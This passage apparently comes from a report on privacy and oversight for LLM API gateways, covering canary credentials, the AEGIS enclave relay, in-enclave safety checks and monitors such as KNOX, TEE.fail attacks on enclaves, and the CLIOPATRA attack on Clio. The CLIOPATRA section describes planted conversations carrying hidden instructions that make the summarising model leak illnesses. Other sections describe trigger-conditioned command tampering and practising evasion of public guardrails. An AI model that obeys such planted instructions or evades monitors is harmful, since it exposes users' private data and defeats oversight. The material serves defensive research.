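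A company can use canary credentials as Dragos did, but on a smaller scale. It could put one canary only in the gateway's stored logs, send a set of others in live prompts through the gateway, and send another set in live prompts directly to the inference provider. If someone uses only the canary from the logs, the logs have probably leaked. If someone uses canaries from both sets of live prompts, the thief is probably at the provider.

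Several canaries work better than one because a thief may test only some of what they steal. If a thief has a 10% chance of trying each stolen credential, a single canary will probably go unused, but 20 canaries give an 88% chance that at least one is tried. The alert still comes only after the text has been stolen.

### How AEGIS keeps text from the gateway's operator

Even with all of these measures, the gateway can still read live text that the laptop hasn't removed. Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS, published in June 2026, to stop the gateway's operator from reading this text without requiring the inference provider to change anything. In AEGIS, a small relay inside an enclave handles the text, while the rest of the gateway runs on an ordinary machine, the host, and handles logins, accounts and billing.

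1. Before anyone uses the gateway, the customer reviews the relay's published source code, builds the program from it and calculates its measurement, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes. The customer also checks that the operator has entered the same release in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
2. A small program on Osei's laptop, called a sidecar, connects to the enclave and sends a random number.
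3. The enclave returns an attestation, signed by the hardware platform. It contains the measurement of the running program, the random number and a fingerprint of the enclave's certificate. The random number shows that the attestation is new, and the fingerprint ties it to this connection.
4. The sidecar checks all three. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing. If everything matches, it sends Osei's prompt.
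5. The relay decrypts the prompt and requests an account from the host. This request includes Osei's gateway credential and the model's name, but none of the prompt.
6. The host returns the provider's name and a provider key. The relay takes the provider's address from a list built into the measured program, so the host can't redirect the text.
7. The relay sends the prompt to the provider unchanged and passes the answer back unchanged. It reports only the token count, status and timing to the host.

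The check in step 4 comes before any text leaves the laptop. Xie and colleagues point out that some existing enclave gateways let customers verify the enclave only after it has answered, when a fake enclave would already have the prompt.

An attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe, so somebody has to read the code. The relay has only 851 lines, which makes that practical. By a broader count that Xie and colleagues applied to both systems, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the nearest open-source equivalent has 10,434. They also planted ten flaws in the code, one at a time, and asked two coding assistants to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither reported a flaw in the clean version. A flaw hidden by an attacker would probably be harder to find than these.

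### What the AEGIS tests showed

Xie and colleagues tried four attacks on an ordinary gateway and on AEGIS:

- changing a tool call
- replacing a package with a similarly named one, as in the `csv-toolz` example
- changing a command only when a chosen trigger appears, so that routine tests find nothing
- searching the traffic for secrets

All four succeeded on the ordinary gateway and failed on AEGIS, because each needs readable text and the host has none. The team recorded the traffic passing through the host and found only encrypted data.

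The delay AEGIS adds is too small to be a convincing reason to reject the design. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, while a typical model call takes about a second. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave itself accounts for only about 2 milliseconds. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request. Opening a verified session took another 12 milliseconds.

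The inference provider still reads everything, so AEGIS would not have stopped the thefts that Dragos found inside three providers. Xie and colleagues connected AEGIS to three services, including OpenRouter, an aggregator. A customer who used AEGIS with OpenRouter would hide the text from the gateway's operator, but OpenRouter and whichever provider it chose could still read it.

The host can also see how long each message is and when each piece of an answer arrives. Models send their answers a few characters at a time, so the sizes of the encrypted pieces can reveal the length of each word fragment. Earlier researchers reconstructed some text from such patterns. A gateway operator is well placed to do the same, because it can send known text through its own accounts and see what patterns result. Padding every piece to the same size would hide the lengths, but AEGIS doesn't yet do this.

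AEGIS does not protect the provider keys from the host, which stores them and supplies one for each request, so malware like the October version of LiteLLM could still steal them. Xie and colleagues suggest encrypting the keys so that only the enclave can use them, but their prototype doesn't do this.

### A relay that nobody can inspect

The operator of an AEGIS gateway can still see who sent a request, control spending and cut off an agent. The operator can't search prompts for patients' records, stop one dangerous command while allowing others, or find out which package an assistant installed. The design can't distinguish a security team looking for a leak from an intruder looking for passwords, because both would need the same readable text.

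The same conflict arises with methods that use mathematics instead of protected hardware. *FuseFSS* (2026) presents a faster way for two servers to run a model together without revealing the prompt to the service provider. It acknowledges that this could make abuse harder to monitor. As partial remedies, it suggests controlling who can log in, limiting how many requests they make, and checking the final output where the system deliberately reveals it.

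How much the conflict matters depends on whose gateway it is. A programmer who buys access from an unknown reseller doesn't want the reseller to inspect anything, so the programmer loses no useful oversight if the relay can't read the traffic. A hospital that installed a gateway to catch patients' records would lose its main reason for having one if the gateway couldn't read prompts. If the hospital uses a hosted gateway, it could inspect prompts on its own machines before sending them through the vendor's enclave. The hospital would keep its oversight and the vendor couldn't read the text, but readable text would again collect on the hospital's machines.

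### Checking text inside the enclave

The check can also run inside the enclave, which then releases only the result. Osei's employer might learn that the gateway blocked a request at 14:02 because it contained a card number, without seeing the request. Several recent systems provide parts of this design.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing reviews text automatically and releases only a limited set of predefined safety signals, according to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026). The paper's own system, CORDE, is designed to guard against a provider that would look at private data if users wouldn't notice. A service in a separate enclave records what the provider has declared it will disclose, so the provider can't hide a disclosure without risking detection.

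*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* applies the idea to routing and billing. Its enclave enforces the operator's rules and a customer-set contract covering the permitted providers, models and prices. The gateway's operator therefore couldn't swap in a cheaper model, though the bill would still depend on the token count the provider reports.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of developers who advertise a safety check but don't run it. They put the check and the agent in an enclave, which signs a statement that the check ran on a particular request and answer. Running in the enclave took 34% longer on average, and the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one. The statement doesn't prove that the answer is safe. One of the checks they used, Llama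 Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. A dishonest developer can also practise getting past the check, because its code is public.

The prototype isn't designed to hide messages from the developer, and it sent the text to outside services, including OpenRouter, to run the models. To keep prompts private, a gateway would have to run its checking model inside an enclave too, which would need more powerful and expensive hardware.

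*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that makes most checks without relying on a model's judgment. It is for regulators testing an AI agent before its release. One model reads the user's request and lists the expected tool calls in order. A monitor inside an enclave then blocks any call that doesn't exactly match the next one on the list. This would catch `csv-toolz` if the list contained `csv-tools`, however harmless the new name looked. But a coding assistant usually chooses its next command after seeing the result of the last one, so a list written in advance would often block useful work.

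KNOX uses a model as a judge for data protection law, where no exact comparison is possible, and Duddu and colleagues don't claim that the judge is always right. KNOX also records the tool calls themselves, because it is designed to hide the developer's model from regulators but not the user's text, so a private gateway would have to release less than KNOX does.

Even a bare verdict can reveal a lot if the employer can write any rule. A rule that flags the word "union" would give the employer the names of people who used it, without showing a single prompt. Twenty yes-or-no rules allow more than a million combinations of verdicts, enough to reveal a good deal about what someone wrote. The company could prevent this by building the rules into the measured program. Any new rule would then change the measurement, and laptops would not connect until somebody had reviewed the change. Staff representatives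 could take part in that review, which would protect employees better than a written promise. But urgent rules, such as one blocking a newly discovered malicious package, would take longer to introduce.

Security staff also can't check a filter's verdict without seeing the prompt. If the filter reports a card number, they can't tell whether it found a real one or a 16-digit order number. They could ask Osei to show them the prompt, which works for honest mistakes but not for deliberate theft.

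### Physical attacks on enclaves

All of these enclave designs depend on the hardware. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that an enclave separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and the person whose data it processes. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the protection as strong but not absolute, because the machine's operator and the hardware manufacturer could defeat it together. In 2025, researchers showed that an operator with physical access might not need the manufacturer's help.

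The TEE.fail attack, which became public in October 2025, uses a device placed between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) built the device for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

The device reads only encrypted memory, but the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). An attacker can therefore build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them when they reappear. Chuang and colleagues watched the memory while an Intel processor signed an attestation, and used such a dictionary to work out the signing key.

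With that key, they could sign a statement that any program was running in a genuine Intel enclave when it was running on an ordinary machine. If a gateway relied on Intel's attestations, Osei's sidecar would accept the forgery and send the prompt to a program the attacker could read. Chuang and colleagues also broke the protection of applications built with Phala's dstack software, and passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from software running in a protected virtual machine.

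Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, which also used a device attached to memory but worked on an older type of memory. Battering RAM gives an attacker access to protected data by making several memory addresses lead to the same physical location.

Intel said the new research did not change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope for its enclaves. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix. The Hacker News (2025) reported at the time that there was no evidence of criminals using TEE.fail, and that software defences would probably be expensive. A complete fix would require new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for it as unrealistic as of 2026.

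The manufacturers' replies are consistent with their earlier documents, which left physical security to the data centre. But some services advertise enclaves as a way for customers to avoid having to trust whoever runs the machine. Some of these services now check that a server is in a known data centre, or accept only specific chips they know are in secure places. This makes an attack harder, but customers must again trust the people who guard the building.

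Restricting physical access to the servers isn't always enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives the key that signs its attestations.

AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which Chuang and colleagues did not report attacking. A gateway operator who rents a machine from Amazon also can't attach anything to its memory. But Amazon both runs the machines and signs the attestations, so no independent chip maker vouches for the enclave. This is reasonable for a customer who trusts Amazon more than an unknown reseller. An enclave on a server in the reseller's own office would give that customer much less assurance.

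### Analysing conversations without reading them

Some oversight concerns patterns across many people, such as whether staff often ask for help with a confusing billing system. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to answer such questions about its users. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for overall without showing any one person's searches.

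Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, leaving out identifying details. Another program groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or users. Claude then writes a short description of each remaining group, and a further check looks for private information in the descriptions. Researchers see only the descriptions and totals.

The loss of detail makes mistakes hard to find. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each. It reported that badly worded questions could put conversations in misleading categories without anyone noticing, because nobody could read the originals. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing is wrong.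 An employer that asked what each worker was unhappy about would get an answer for every worker, including those who were not unhappy.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether Clio's summaries could reveal one person's secrets. Suppose an attacker knows someone's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. If Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that mention the same details, so that together with the target's conversation they form a group just large enough to keep. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to name the illness.

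The team ran a copy of Clio on 1,000 public conversations and inserted 100 invented medical conversations as targets. When the copy used Claude models, the best attack identified 39% of the illnesses, compared with 22% for an attacker who guessed without seeing the summaries. In a more cautious version, the attacker answered only when a summary named an illness. When the attacker knew five symptoms, this version extracted 26% of the illnesses from 1,000 conversations, 8% from 10,000 and 2% from 100,000, and the answers were always right.

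Anthropic had a team at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify people from the summaries produced for the outside researchers, and the team could not identify anyone. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical, partly because the company uses a random sample and reveals a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not test the case where an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, knows a study's design and plants conversations to suit it.

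In Anthropic's own studies, random sampling is a strong defence against an attack on a particular person. Suppose users hold 100 million conversations during a study and Anthropic samples 250,000, or one in 400. An attacker would have to plant about 19,600 conversations to get an average of 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included.

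A company that used a similar tool on its gateway might analyse all 10,000 conversations from a month, and colleagues often know each other's ages and symptoms. But each account belongs to a named employee, so an attacker couldn't easily create new ones. Keeping only groups that include at least ten employees would stop one person from planting a whole group. The rule would also hide anything that fewer than ten employees do, which probably includes most deliberate misuse.

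According to Anthropic's help page, employees who use Clio for research have no access to the raw conversations. But for safety work the company uses a different version, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results back to individual accounts.
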